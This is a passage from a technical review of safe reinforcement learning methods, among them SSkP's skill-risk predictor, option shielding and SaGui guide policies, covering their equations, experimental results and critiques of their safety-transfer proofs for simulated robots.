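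The unsafe examples must also be varied. Kirichenko and colleagues trained flows on images with a similar contrastive objective. A flow trained to give low likelihoods to photographs of celebrities still gave house numbers about the same likelihoods as its own training photographs. When house numbers were the negative examples, the celebrity photographs still had likelihoods close to those of the training photographs. In an earlier experiment they cite, the negative set was a very broad image collection, and the flow gave its training images higher likelihoods than images from every other benchmark set. By analogy, an arm whose unsafe examples are all collisions with the walls may learn nothing about dropping the object, unless the same movements cause both.

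To reduce the human work of collecting data, Quessy, Richardson and East (2025), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Minimal Supervision*, replace human demonstrations and hand-designed controllers with recordings from an agent that explores without a task. They found that the later safe learning needs enough demonstrations to work well, and that the collecting agent has to balance varied behavior against good behavior. This agent presumably has accidents while exploring, so it should run in a simulator or in a laboratory where accidents do little harm.

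LSPC, the latent-space method from the previous section, makes gentler use of unsafe data. Koirala, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *Latent Safety-Constrained Policy Approach for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning*, train a variational autoencoder to reproduce recorded actions and multiply each action's training loss by

$$\exp\big(\lambda\,(V_c(s) - Q_c(s,a))\big),$$

where $Q_c$ is the estimated future cost of the action and $V_c$ the estimate for the state as a whole. With $\lambda = 1$, an action whose expected cost is 3 above the state's value counts about 5% as much as an average one. The weight never becomes negative, so training has no runaway term like SAFER's. It is also graded, which helps with actions that are only sometimes unsafe, and it depends on future cost, so it can count against a move that leads to a collision several steps later. A second encoder then searches for high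 reward within the most probable part of the latent space.

This still assumes that the center of the latent space is safe. An autoencoder's decoder is continuous too, so if some latent vectors near the center decode to passing the post on the left and others to passing it on the right, some in between will decode to hitting it. Koirala and colleagues also still need recordings of both safe and unsafe behavior, with every step labeled with a cost. *Skill-based Safe Reinforcement Learning with Risk Planning* (2025) reduces the labeling by using positive-unlabeled learning, which needs labeled examples of only one class.

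## Predicting the risk of a skill before executing it

SAFER tries to keep dangerous actions out of the skill space. Hanping Zhang and Yuhong Guo's method, SSkP (safe skill planning), instead leaves an ordinary skill space as it is and trains a separate network to score each candidate skill for danger before the robot executes it. They describe it in *Skill-based Safe Reinforcement Learning with Risk Planning*, which appeared in its final form in 2026.

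SSkP uses SPiRL's skills, so each latent vector $z$ stands for a sequence of $H = 10$ actions. It adds a risk predictor $P_\zeta(c = 1 \mid s, z)$, a small neural network that estimates the probability that executing skill $z$ in state $s$ leads to a violation. A violation is an accident, such as a fall, and ends the episode.

### Learning from a few accidents

The predictor first trains on demonstrations, which contain few accidents. If a violation follows within $H$ steps, Zhang and Guo label the pair of state and skill as unsafe. They don't label the other pairs as safe, because a skill can end without an accident and still leave the robot on the verge of one. Those pairs count as unknown. Positive-unlabeled learning is the name for training a classifier on known examples of one class and an unlabeled mixture of both. ("Positive" means unsafe here.)

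The loss is

$$\lambda L^1(D_p) + \max\big(-\xi,\; L^0(D_u) - \lambda L^0(D_p)\big),$$

where $D_p$ contains the unsafe pairs, $D_u$ the unknown ones, and $\lambda$ is the estimated share of all pairs that are unsafe. $L^1$ is the average of $-\ln P_\zeta$ over a set, so it penalizes low risk ratings. $L^0$ is the average of $-\ln(1 - P_\zeta)$ and penalizes high ones.

The first term raises the ratings of known unsafe pairs. $L^0(D_u)$ lowers the ratings of all unknown pairs, including unsafe ones that should be rated high, and the subtraction corrects for this. Suppose 5% of the unknown pairs are unsafe, and the predictor rates every unsafe pair at 0.9 and every safe one at 0.05. Then $L^0(D_u)$ is 0.164. The correction subtracts the unsafe pairs' share, $0.05 \times 2.30 = 0.115$, and leaves the 0.049 contributed by the safe pairs.

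The maximum guards against memorization. If the network learns to rate the known unsafe pairs at 0.9999 and the hidden ones still at 0.9, the correction grows to 0.46 and the difference becomes negative, although a true loss of this kind cannot be negative. Without a floor, the network could keep lowering the loss by rating a handful of known unsafe pairs ever closer to 1. SSkP sets $\xi$ to 0, so the difference stops affecting the loss once it falls to zero.

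Kiryo, Niu and colleagues (2017) introduced the floor in *Positive-Unlabeled Learning with Non-Negative Risk Estimator*. They trained a network to tell even handwritten digits from odd ones, using 100 labeled even digits and 59,900 unlabeled images. Without the floor, the error on new digits rose as training went on. Adding the floor brought the final error below that of a network trained on 100 labeled even digits and 50 labeled odd ones.

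Kiryo and colleagues assume that the labeled positives are a random sample of all positives. SSkP's labeled positives are not, because they all come from the last ten steps before an accident. The unlabeled positives are more likely to be skills that lead to a later accident. If a skill's last action leaves the arm moving too fast to stop and the arm hits the wall on step 11, the skill is left unlabeled, and few of the labeled examples resemble it. Thomas, Luo and Ma (2022), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future*, call such states irrecoverable and assume that the violation always comes within some fixed number of steps. SSkP's label covers only the skill itself. Extending it by that number of steps would include these cases.

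The offline labels have a more serious problem. Because a violation ends the recording, nearly every unsafe state has fewer than ten recorded actions after it, too few to encode as a skill. Zhang and Guo therefore draw a skill from the skill prior for each recorded state and label it with the recorded outcome. But the robot did not execute that skill. If the recorded arm moved left into a wall and the drawn skill moves right, moving right gets the unsafe label. Given the state, the drawn skill is independent of the recorded outcome, so the predictor can learn from these labels which states are dangerous but not which skills are dangerous in them.

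### Searching for a low-risk skill

SSkP chooses a skill using the cross-entropy method, a general search procedure. In each round, it draws 512 skills from a normal distribution, keeps the 64 with the lowest predicted risk, and fits a new normal distribution to them by taking the mean and variance of each component. The first round starts from the policy's own distribution. After six rounds, SSkP draws the skill to execute from the final distribution.

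In a smaller version, each skill is a single number $z$, with negative values moving the arm left and positive values moving it right. The predicted risk is $0.02 + 0.1(z+1)^2$, which has a minimum of 2% at $z = -1$. The planner draws six skills from the policy's distribution, which has mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and keeps two.

| | Round 1 | Round 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Mean and standard deviation | 0 and 1 | −0.85 and 0.35 |
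| Sampled skills | −1.2, −0.5, −0.1, 0.3, 0.8, 1.5 | −1.35, −1.1, −0.95, −0.75, −0.6, −0.3 |
| Predicted risk | 2%, 5%, 10%, 19%, 34%, 65% | 3%, 2%, 2%, 3%, 4%, 7% |
| Skills kept | −1.2, −0.5 | −1.1, −0.95 |

The average predicted risk of the samples falls from 22% to 3%, and the next round would start from a mean of about −1.03 and a standard deviation of 0.08.

Reward affects this search only through the starting distribution. The planner also considers only how the skills rank by risk, so if every risk in the example were a thousand times smaller, it would choose the same skills. The arm would still go left, even though going straight would be practically safe and perhaps far more useful. The planner could avoid this by keeping the policy's choice whenever the risk of that choice is below a threshold.

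The search also tends to favor candidates that the predictor wrongly rates as safe, because it examines 3,072 candidates per decision and prefers those with the lowest risk ratings. Khattar and colleagues saw the same problem when they increased the number of candidate actions. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Receding-Horizon Safety Critic and Differentiable Action Shields* (Ju, Peters and Arenz, 2026) uses several critics to predict whether a walking robot will stay up over the next steps. It combines their predictions using conditional value at risk, which averages the most pessimistic part of a distribution, so a single overconfident critic has less influence. In simulation, the robot had fewer catastrophic failures under disturbances, and its returns were competitive.

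### Updating the predictor and the policy

In the target task, the robot executes the ten decoded actions and stops early if a violation occurs. SSkP then adds new state-skill pairs to the unsafe set if there was a violation and to the unknown set otherwise, and it retrains the predictor after each episode. One new pair contains the skill the robot executed. The others, up to nine, combine the states along the way with skills newly sampled from the prior. The predictor therefore has to learn which skills are dangerous in a given state mostly from the one pair with the executed skill, and it gets an unsafe example only when a violation occurs. This limits how much the demonstrations can protect the robot at the start.

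Soft actor-critic trains the policy on the reward collected over each skill. As in SPiRL, a KL penalty keeps the policy close to the skill prior. The policy's objective contains no cost term, although an accident ends the episode and so prevents the policy from collecting later reward. The KL penalty does not apply to the planner, which can move away from the prior toward skills that were rare in the predictor's training data.

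### Results on four simulated robots

Zhang and Guo tested SSkP on four simulated robots that earn reward by moving forward. The four-legged Ant, the one-legged Hopper and the human-like Humanoid must not fall over, and the Cheetah must not touch the ground with its head. They trained each method for one million steps.

The three baselines were CPQ; Recovery RL, which switches to a backup policy when it predicts danger; and SMBPO (Thomas and colleagues), which learns a model of the robot's dynamics, simulates ten steps ahead and penalizes predicted accidents. The table gives the reward per step divided by the total number of violations, multiplied by 1,000, with standard deviations over five runs.

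| Robot | SSkP | SMBPO | Recovery RL | CPQ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 23.54 ± 15.96 | 28.68 ± 16.74 | 13.12 ± 13.20 | 11.80 ± 2.17 |
| Cheetah | 173.72 ± 28.66 | 147.00 ± 37.63 | 146.30 ± 21.98 | 92.25 ± 44.68 |
| Hopper | 8.86 ± 1.93 | 5.74 ± 1.15 | 7.10 ± 1.91 | 6.21 ± 0.71 |
| Humanoid | 0.72 ± 0.34 | 0.69 ± 0.10 | 0.71 ± 0.24 | 0.38 ± 0.05 |

SSkP has the best ratio in three of the four environments, but its lead on Humanoid is negligible. With five runs, its advantage over Recovery RL is less than two standard errors in every environment. Its advantage over SMBPO on Hopper is clearer, at about three standard errors. The 2025 preprint reports identical averages but attributes them to three runs, so the number of runs is uncertain.

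SSkP's gains in the ratio seem to come mostly from reward. On Cheetah, Hopper and Humanoid, it had about as many violations as the next-best method, excluding CPQ, which had the fewest violations but learned little. SMBPO won on Ant, but the win is less impressive because its agent never learned to move well there.

The 100,000 steps of demonstrations came from an SMBPO agent that had trained for ten million steps, ten times as long as any method in the comparison. Because the demonstrations show this agent performing the target task, the experiment does not test whether the skills and risk ratings transfer to a new task. The accident counts also exclude accidents during the agent's ten million training steps.

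Zhang and Guo cite SAFER but do not use it as a baseline, so their experiments do not show whether scoring skills works better than building safety into the skill space.

Zhang and Guo tested SSkP on Ant and Hopper with parts of the method removed. Without the risk predictor, the method amounts to SPiRL, and it did worst. A simpler planner that draws 512 skills from the policy and executes the one with the lowest predicted risk did better. The full search did best, with higher reward and fewer violations than the simpler planner, so on these two robots the benefit of the extra search outweighed the harm from the predictor's errors. Zhang and Guo also show that predicted risk falls over the six rounds of the search on all four robots. This confirms that the search finds skills predicted to be safe, but it doesn't show how often those skills are safe when executed.

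SSkP depends heavily on the amount of recorded data:

| Share of the demonstrations | Ant | Hopper |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 23.54 ± 15.96 | 8.86 ± 1.93 |
| 50% | 19.30 ± 9.33 | 7.96 ± 1.23 |
| 20% | 15.09 ± 10.56 | 6.17 ± 1.15 |
| 10% | 10.06 ± 6.79 | 4.94 ± 0.88 |

With a tenth of the data, SSkP averages lower than every baseline on both robots, including SMBPO, which uses no demonstrations. Recovery RL and CPQ had the full dataset. The skills, the prior and the predictor all learn from the same recordings, so the experiment can't show which of them the smaller dataset harms most.

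### Estimating the safety of the skill that was really executed

A method from November 2026 avoids SSkP's labeling problem. Ascari, Tamassia and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Option Shielding*, work with options, which are given behaviors that run until a stopping condition. Their simulated car drives on a city grid, and each of its four options takes it to the next intersection in one direction. A set of logical rules gives the probability that a single move is safe, for instance by checking for pedestrians in the next cell. A critic extends this to the whole option $o$ with the relation

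$$P(\text{safe} \mid s, o) = \mathbb{E}\big[P(\text{safe} \mid s, a)\,\big(\beta(s') + (1 - \beta(s'))\,P(\text{safe} \mid s', o)\big)\big],$$

where $\beta(s')$ is the probability that the option stops in the next state. The critic multiplies the safety of the present move by the safety of the rest of the option, or by 1 if the option stops. It learns from every step of the option that the car is actually executing, so it can tell two options apart in the same state.

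The method then multiplies the policy's probability for each option by that option's estimated safety and rescales the results to sum to 1. Unlike SSkP's search, this preserves the policy's preferences among equally safe options, but it can leave a lot of risk. If the policy chooses a shortcut 90% of the time and a detour 10% of the time, and their estimated safety is 0.1 and 0.95, the reweighted policy still takes the shortcut 49% of the time, and further training has to reduce the remaining risk.

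On one map, the car repeats its previous move with probability 0.3 regardless of the policy's output, so braking just before a pedestrian may fail. A version that checked only the next move performed near-optimally but had many more violations. The option critic reduced violations by 75% when it learned during the task and by 98% when Ascari and colleagues trained it beforehand.

Pretraining can use data from any policy over the options, because an option's safety doesn't depend on how often the policy chooses it. But collecting the data still requires executing dangerous options, so the larger reduction is useful mainly when a simulator matches the target task. The experiments also assume correct rules and noise-free sensors. SSkP requires observed accidents instead of such rules.

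### Using familiarity as the risk estimate

*Lyapunov-Guided Self-Alignment* (Han, Kim and Lee, 2026) adapts a trained offline policy at test time without retraining it. The policy is a transformer that chooses actions based on the preceding states and actions, so adding a few steps to the start of its input can change its behavior. The method, SAS (self-alignment for safety), selects these steps from trajectories that the transformer simulates with a learned model of the environment.

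SAS measures risk by $E(s,a) = -\ln \hat\rho(s,a)$, where $\hat\rho$ estimates how often the policy visits a state and action, so rare pairs have a high $E$. From the starting state, SAS generates five imagined trajectories and picks the one with the lowest maximum $E$. It uses a short segment of that trajectory as a prompt to generate five more, and scores each by how many steps satisfy a Lyapunov condition. A segment of the highest-scoring trajectory becomes the prompt for the real episode. A Lyapunov function never increases along a system's path, which keeps the system inside a region. Under the paper's definitions, however, a step satisfies the condition when the next pair is at least as rare as the current one, which is hard to reconcile with the aim of staying among pairs the policy visits often.

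SAS uses no cost signal to select its prompts, so it relies on familiar behavior being safe. Han and colleagues acknowledge that safety depends on the dataset. They argue that the assumption holds in DSRL because its recordings concentrate in safe regions. But in their own results, imitating all the recordings exceeded the cost limit on 6 of 12 Safety-Gymnasium tasks. In a separate test with mediocre recordings of a hopper robot, the robot failed in every episode, with or without SAS.

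On the 12 tasks, adding SAS to CDT, which learns from cost labels, lowered the average cost from 1.18 to 0.90 times the limit at about the same reward and raised the number of tasks within the limit from 3 to 9. With SAS, a transformer trained without cost information improved from 1.24 to 1.03. Much of that second improvement has little to do with the Lyapunov condition, because a randomly chosen imagined prompt lowered the cost to 1.13, and even a prompt from the trajectory with the rarest step lowered it to 1.17. The share of episodes with any violation hardly changed, from 89% to 87%.

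The paper also derives a bound on the probability that the selected trajectory leaves the familiar region. One of its two terms is $p^{NT}$, where $p$ is the probability that a step is too rare, $N$ is the number of imagined trajectories and $T$ is their length. This term is the probability that every step of every trajectory is too rare, but a single such step is enough for a trajectory to leave the region. With $p = 0.1$, $N = 5$ and $T = 100$, the term is practically zero, while the probability that all five trajectories leave the region is above 99.9% if steps are independent, as the proof assumes. Even a corrected bound would only limit the probability that an imagined trajectory leaves the familiar region, not the probability of a real accident.

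### Safe subgoals and imagined steps

*Imagine to Ensure Safety in Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* (Gorbov, Latyshev and Panov, 2026) learns a risk estimate from actual costs. In its method, ITES, a high-level policy sets a subgoal every 10 or 20 steps and a low-level policy tries to reach it. A cost model, trained on states with known costs, predicts whether a position near the agent is safe, and the high-level policy learns to prefer subgoals that the model rates as safe. Because a safe subgoal may lie behind an obstacle, a second critic estimates the cost of the rest of the episode, and a Lagrange multiplier penalizes subgoals for which that estimate is high.

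The low-level policy can also cause a violation on the way to a safe subgoal. While this policy trains, a learned world model simulates a random number of the policy's next steps, and the cost model rates the final state. Rating one randomly chosen step gives an unbiased estimate of the average safety over the simulated steps. Adding up the ratings of all the steps made training less stable. These checks change how the policies learn, but ITES has no planner like SSkP's to reject an action just before the robot executes it.

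ITES assumes that cost depends only on the state, that nearby observations are enough to judge a subgoal, and that the world model stays accurate until the next subgoal. Subgoals help with the last assumption by keeping imagined rollouts short. When Gorbov and colleagues removed the high-level policy, they could not extend the rollouts beyond ten steps because the world model diverged, and costs were much higher.

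In a C-shaped maze with a cost limit of 25 per episode, a four-legged robot trained with ITES reached the goal 88% of the time at an average cost of 15.2. Three methods without subgoals also stayed within the limit, but only because the robot hardly moved, and it never reached the goal. The standard deviation of ITES's cost in this maze, 17.3, casts doubt on Gorbov and colleagues' claim that it met the limit consistently across runs. If that figure describes the spread across the five runs, they cannot all have stayed between 0 and 25.

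Those costs were measured at the end of training. ITES has no controlled setting, so it starts with 30,000 random steps in the target task to train both models. After these steps, the cost model identifies only 20–30% of the hazardous states in the maze, and it takes about 500,000 steps to become reasonably accurate.

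## Training a guide policy before the task is known

Engineers often know what is dangerous for a robot before they know what job it will do. A maker of delivery robots can simulate people, shelves and wet floors before each customer decides where the robot should drive. Yang and colleagues model this problem with a controlled setting that has a cost signal but no reward signal. The reward becomes available only with the target task.

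The SaGui method (short for "safe guide") trains a guide policy without a reward from any target task, so the same guide can help many students, each learning a different task, without being retrained for each one.

### A reason to move

A robot that stays parked has zero cost and satisfies every cost limit, so a limit alone gives the guide no reason to move. SaGui therefore trains it on a substitute objective:

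$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t \big(\|f(s_{t+1}) - f(s_t)\| + \alpha\, \mathcal{H}(\pi(\cdot \mid s_t))\big)\Big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t c_t\Big] \le d_S.$$

The function $f$ extracts the part of the state in which movement counts, such as the robot's position, so the first term is the distance covered in one step. $\mathcal{H}$ is the policy's entropy, $-\sum_a \pi(a \mid s) \ln \pi(a \mid s)$, which is highest when all actions are equally likely. The weight $\alpha$ is fixed, and $d_S$ is the cost limit in the source task. SAC-Lagrangian solves the problem.

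Maximizing entropy alone does not ensure that a guide explores widely. A robot on a line that steps forward or back at random has the highest possible entropy, but after 100 steps it is usually within about ten steps of its starting point. In Yang and colleagues' simulated navigation tasks, a guide trained only for entropy was safe but explored a small area. Adding the movement bonus widened that area, and students then needed fewer interactions to find good policies.

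The bonus is crude because it rewards distance, not new places. A robot that circles the same 8 cells at full speed earns as much as one that tours all 100 safe cells. Yang and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest state entropy as a better objective. State entropy, which measures how evenly a policy spreads its visits over the states, is $\ln 8 \approx 2.1$ nats for the circling robot and $\ln 100 \approx 4.6$ nats for the touring one. *SEMDICE* (2025), which has no safety constraint, maximizes state entropy because a policy that covers the state space evenly will come across even a very sparse reward.

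*CEM* (Yang and Spaan, 2023) maximizes state entropy under a cost limit. It estimates entropy from the distance between each visited state and its $k$-th nearest neighbor, since large distances mean the visits are spread out. It applies the limit to undiscounted cost, which can be much larger than discounted cost. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a robot that touches a hazard on 5% of steps has a discounted cost of 5 but touches it 50 times in a 1,000-step episode.

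*Safe Multiagent Coordination via Entropic Exploration* (2024) argues that maximizing policy entropy is bad practice for cooperating agents under strict safety requirements, and rewards novel observations instead. *Global Optimality for Constrained Exploration via Penalty Regularization* (2026) studies the theory of maximizing state entropy under constraints and describes the earlier work, including Yang and Spaan's, as empirical.

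None of these objectives rewards the guide for reducing its cost further once it is within the limit $d_S$. If cutting through the edge of a puddle lets the robot cover more ground, training favors the shortcut until the cost reaches $d_S$.

### Why a parked guide teaches little

A student learns about the target task partly from data the guide collects. If the guide stays still, that data covers only one place, with no goal in reach and no hazard to avoid. SaGui also gives the student a bonus for imitating the guide, and imitating a robot that stays still does not help the student reach a goal.

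Yang and Spaan tested this by training SaGui students with three different guides on two tasks, one in which a small robot had to reach a goal and one in which a car had to press the right button. A guide trained only for policy entropy under the cost limit kept training completely safe, but its student performed worse than one that learned from scratch. A guide trained for state entropy with no cost limit led to high rewards quickly but did not obviously improve safety. Yang and Spaan let the other two guides take over in emergencies, but not this one. The guide trained for state entropy under the limit gave both high reward and safe training.

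Zubia, Simão and Jansen (2025), in *Robust Transfer of Safety-Constrained Reinforcement Learning Agents*, make the same point about the policy of doing nothing. They add that a guide that explores more and takes more risks can lower the total cost, because the student learns more from it. One of their guides had low costs when it acted alone under many physical conditions, but in the worst of those conditions it protected a student very poorly when the student began to learn with it.

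### The transfer theorem

Yang and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, a guide that is safe in the source task is also safe in the target task. In the target task, the robot has sensor readings that the guide never had, such as the direction of the goal. A mapping $m$ converts each target state $s$ into a source state $m(s)$, and the guide acts according to $\pi_g(a \mid m(s))$. In their experiments, the mapping deletes the readings about the goal.

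The theorem assumes that both tasks have the same actions and that the source cost limit is no higher than the target's, $d_S \le d_T$. It also assumes that the mapping merges two target states only if they have the same expected future cost for every first action and every target policy. The appendix also requires the source task's costs and transition probabilities to be weighted averages of the target's, taken over the target states that the mapping merges. So the simulator must be exact in everything that affects safety.

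Yang and colleagues prove the result by induction, but there is a shorter argument. Since merged states have the same future cost under the guide, write $q(x,a)$ for the future cost of action $a$ in any target state that maps to $x$. For each such state $s$,

$$q(x,a) = c_T(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} P_T(s' \mid s,a) \sum_{a'} \pi_g(a' \mid m(s'))\, q(m(s'),a').$$

Here $c_T$ and $P_T$ are the target's costs and transition probabilities. Averaging this equation over the merged states turns them into the source's costs and transition probabilities, $c_S$ and $P_S$:

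$$q(x,a) = c_S(x,a) + \gamma \sum_{x'} P_S(x' \mid x,a) \sum_{a'} \pi_g(a' \mid x')\, q(x',a').$$

This is the equation for the guide's future cost in the source task, $Q_S$. It has only one bounded solution when $\gamma < 1$, so $q = Q_S$. Writing $Q_T$ for the guide's future cost in the target task, we get

$$Q_T(s,a) = Q_S(m(s),a) \le d_S \le d_T.$$

The first inequality is the premise that the guide is safe in the source task, and the second is the assumption about the limits.

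### A robot at a fork

Suppose a robot drives forward to a fork and then turns left or right. The right branch has a puddle, and driving through it incurs a cost of 1. The goal is at the end of the left branch in one task and the right branch in the other, and both tasks have a cost limit of 0.5. The guide turns left 90% of the time, so its expected cost is 0.1.

The mapping may delete the goal's position. The guide doesn't use it, and moving the goal doesn't move the puddle, so the guide's expected cost is 0.1 wherever the goal is.

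If the mapping deletes the puddle's position, a guide can meet the cost limit in the source task and still exceed it in a particular building. Suppose the puddle can be in either branch and the mapping merges the two cases with equal weight. Each branch then has an expected cost of 0.5 in the source task, so every guide exactly meets the limit of 0.5, whichever way it turns. But in a building with the puddle on the left, a guide that turns left 90% of the time has an expected cost of 0.9.

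This example also shows a mistake in the premise about merged states. The premise requires merged states to have the same future cost under every target policy, including one that always drives to the goal. When the puddle is on the right, that policy has a future cost of 1 if the goal is on the right and 0 if it is on the left. Read literally, the premise therefore does not allow merging these two states, which rules out the mapping that Yang and colleagues use. Zubia and colleagues repeat the definition and write that it is easy to show that their goal-deleting mapping satisfies it.

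The proof needs a much weaker assumption, because it uses the premise only for the guide, which cannot see the goal. A simple sufficient condition is that, for each action, merged states have the same immediate cost and the same probability of moving to each group of merged states. Removing the goal from the state meets this condition if the goal affects neither the robot's motion nor the cost. It would not meet the condition if the goal were a person the robot could run into.

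### Safe from where?

Yang and colleagues define a policy as safe if its expected cost from the start of an episode is within the limit. But the proof uses the much stronger premise that the future cost is within the limit from every state and after every first action.

No guide can meet the stronger premise at the fork, even if its expected cost from the start is only 0.1. Turning right incurs a cost of 1, which exceeds the limit of 0.5, whatever the guide does next.

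The theorem still holds for the weaker definition if corresponding states are equally likely as starting states in both tasks. The guide's future cost is the same in corresponding states, so its average cost from the start is then also the same. The formula in the paper's appendix doesn't ensure this condition. If the goal is equally likely to be left or right and the two states have equal weights, the formula gives the merged starting state a probability of one half instead of one. Adding the two probabilities without the weights corrects this.

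However, the weaker result doesn't cover a guide that takes over in the middle of an episode. By then the student may have put the robot in a state that the guide would rarely reach by itself. To address this, Yang and colleagues train the guide to keep its estimated future cost within the limit in states from its replay buffer, the store of its past experience. They write that this basically ensures the bound even when the first step is unsafe. But the Lagrange multiplier responds to the average over those states, so low costs in most of them can offset a high cost in a few. The constraint also doesn't cover states outside the buffer.

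### When a premise fails

If the target robot lacks an action that the guide uses, such as reversing, the guide's policy is undefined on that robot and the theorem does not apply. Extra actions in the target task are less of a problem. The guide never chooses them, so its expected cost from the start is unchanged, but the theorem no longer bounds the cost after a student has taken one.

Setting the source task's cost limit above the target's does limited harm, because the guide has the same cost in both tasks. A guide trained with a limit of 25 has a cost of at most 25 in the target task, even if the target's limit is 8. If its measured cost in the simulator was only 3, it is still safe in the target task.

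Slippery ground is worse, because it makes the simulator's transition probabilities wrong. Suppose the guide drives at 1 meter per second and starts to brake 30 centimeters from a puddle. If it decelerates at 2 meters per second squared, it needs 25 centimeters and stops just short. With half the grip, it needs 50 centimeters and stops 20 centimeters inside the puddle. Its sensor readings and braking command are the same in both cases, but the theorem no longer bounds its cost on the slippery ground.

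Zubia and colleagues extend the theorem to altered dynamics. If the guide is safe under all dynamics within a distance $\delta$ of the simulator's, and $\delta$ is large enough to include any dynamics the target might have, then the guide is safe in the target. This is true almost by definition, and the difficulty is finding such a guide. Zubia and colleagues acknowledge that one may not exist when $\delta$ is large. The guide is also trained without interacting with the target task, so its training cannot show how large $\delta$ must be.

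Their practical method disturbs the guide's actions during training, for example with random noise. They then tested the guides in three simulated environments with 64 combinations of mass and friction, varying each parameter between 0.5 and 1.5 times its original value. The table gives the cost under the worst combination.

| Guide | Environment 1 | Environment 2 | Environment 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
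| Cost limit in training | 5 | 8 | 25 |
| No action noise | 805 | 863 | 537 |
| Noise weight 0.29 | 3 | 96 | 859 |
| Best noise weight for each environment | 2 | 91 | 90 |

The simplest environment was the only one where any of these guides stayed within the limit in the worst case. The amount of noise that worked there gave a worse result than no noise in the third environment. Zubia and colleagues trained only one guide per setting and warn against drawing conclusions about the best amount of noise.

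Neither theorem guarantees safety against a hazard that is absent from the source task. Zubia and colleagues let the dynamics vary, but their proof still uses the simulator's cost function for the target. If the simulator contains puddles but no glass vases, the guide isn't trained to avoid vases and may have no sensor reading for them. The movement bonus probably makes this worse, since a guide that covers a lot of ground is more likely to hit a vase than one that stays still. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that the source task may provide no useful safety information if the cost function changes.

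### What an expert would know

An expert trained on the target task has information that the guide lacks. It has learned which branch of the fork leads to the goal, and if the goal is behind the puddle, it may have learned a way around. Expert Guided Policy Optimization, which Yang and colleagues use for comparison, relies on such an expert to demonstrate the task and to take over when the student becomes unsafe.

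But training the expert requires knowing the task and solving it before the student starts. If the goal changes, the expert may keep driving to the old one, while the guide is as useful as before. A guide that has explored widely may also cope better far from the expert's usual route.

Slutzky, Slor and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does Agentic Safety Fail to Generalize Across Tasks?*, give a reason to expect less from what an agent learns before its task is known. They trained agents to imitate either a safe teacher or one that ignored safety, then gave them new tasks. The agents included a simulated quadcopter and a language model doing customer-relations work. The two teachers were about equally easy to imitate on the training tasks, but the safe one was considerably harder to imitate on new tasks.

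Slutzky and colleagues also prove that, for a class of linear control problems, a small change in the task can change the best controller much more when safety matters than when it doesn't. To illustrate, if a puddle lies between a robot and its goal, and the goal moves slightly across the puddle's center line, the direct route hardly turns, but the shortest dry route switches from the left of the puddle to the right.

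This is consistent with the transfer theorem, because the guide drives the same way whatever the task's goal is. It suggests that finding a safe route to a particular goal, which is left to the student, is harder to learn.

### Exploring the target task itself

Some methods explore the real environment instead of a controlled one before any reward is known. *From Tabula Rasa to Emergent Abilities* (2025) does this with physical robots. It learns a range of skills and requires each skill's expected discounted cost to be at most zero. The cost is positive only in unsafe states, such as a fall. If it is negative in safe states, enough time in those states can offset a fall.

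Theoretical work has looked for stronger guarantees. *A Simple Reward-free Approach to Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Miryoosefi and Jin, 2021) lets the agent explore first and plan for rewards and constraints afterwards, but does not guarantee that the exploration is safe. *Safe Exploration Incurs Nearly No Additional Sample Complexity for Reward-free RL* (Huang, Yang and Liang, 2022) adds that guarantee. Its method, SWEET, starts from a baseline policy whose expected cost is known to be below the limit by a margin $\kappa$.

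SWEET uses the baseline to collect data and learns a model of the environment, along with a bound on the model's error for each policy. Once the model is accurate enough for the baseline, SWEET allows any policy whose predicted cost plus error bound is within the limit. With a limit of 0.10, it allows a policy with a predicted cost of 0.06 and an error bound of 0.03, but not one with a predicted cost of 0.03 and an error bound of 0.08. SWEET executes the allowed policy with the largest error bound, since the model can learn the most from it. *ActSafe* (2024) similarly seeks out uncertainty within a set of policies judged to be safe.

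When the model is accurate enough, SWEET can plan for any reward and any new cost limit that leaves enough room for a safe policy. Huang and colleagues prove that, with high probability, every policy executed during exploration has an expected cost within the limit. They call this zero constraint violation, but individual episodes can still exceed the limit.

The phrase "nearly no additional" in the title refers to how the number of episodes grows with the size of the problem and the required accuracy. For a finite environment, safe exploration multiplies the main term of the bound on episodes by $1/\Delta^2$, where $\Delta$ is the gap between the cost limit and the lowest achievable cost. Huang and colleagues scale costs so that an episode's total is at most 1. With a limit of 0.10 on that scale, $\Delta$ is at most 0.10, so the main term is at least 100 times as large.

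SWEET needs a baseline, which a SaGui guide could provide. If the source cost limit is $\kappa$ below the target's and the simulator exactly models everything that affects safety, the transfer theorem gives the required margin.

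## Handing control from guide to student

A SaGui guide can keep a robot safe in the target task, but it can't head for the goal because it has no sensor reading of where the goal is. The student has that reading but starts out unsafe. Training has to give the student enough control to learn the task while the guide limits the damage. Eventually, the student should be able to act alone.

### A bonus for acting like the guide

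Yang and colleagues train the student with SAC-Lagrangian on a modified reward:

$$r'_t = r_t + \lambda \ln \pi_g(a_t \mid m(s_t)).$$

Here $\lambda$ is the Lagrange multiplier that weights the cost, and $m$ again removes the goal reading. The extra term comes from penalizing the student's KL divergence from the guide. That penalty also contains the logarithm of the student's own action probability, but this part merges with SAC's existing entropy bonus.

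The multiplier therefore also sets how strongly the student imitates the guide. Imitation strengthens while the student's estimated cost is over the limit and weakens once the student is safe.

Suppose both branches of the fork are dry, the goal on the right is worth a reward of 1, and the guide turns left 90% of the time. The bonus then favors turning left by $\lambda \ln(0.9/0.1) \approx 2.2\lambda$. With $\lambda = 2$, this outweighs the reward for reaching the goal, even though turning right is harmless. Turning right becomes the better choice for the student only once $\lambda$ drops below about 0.46. Yang and colleagues also tried a fixed imitation weight and one that declined on a schedule. Training was just as safe with either, but the student improved more slowly.

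The bonus doesn't fade away if the cost limit still restricts the best policy for the task. The multiplier then settles above zero, and the student keeps being rewarded for resembling a guide whose behavior doesn't depend on the goal.

### Two rules for who acts

The bonus affects what the student learns, but a separate rule must determine which policy selects the robot's next action. Yang and colleagues tested two such rules.

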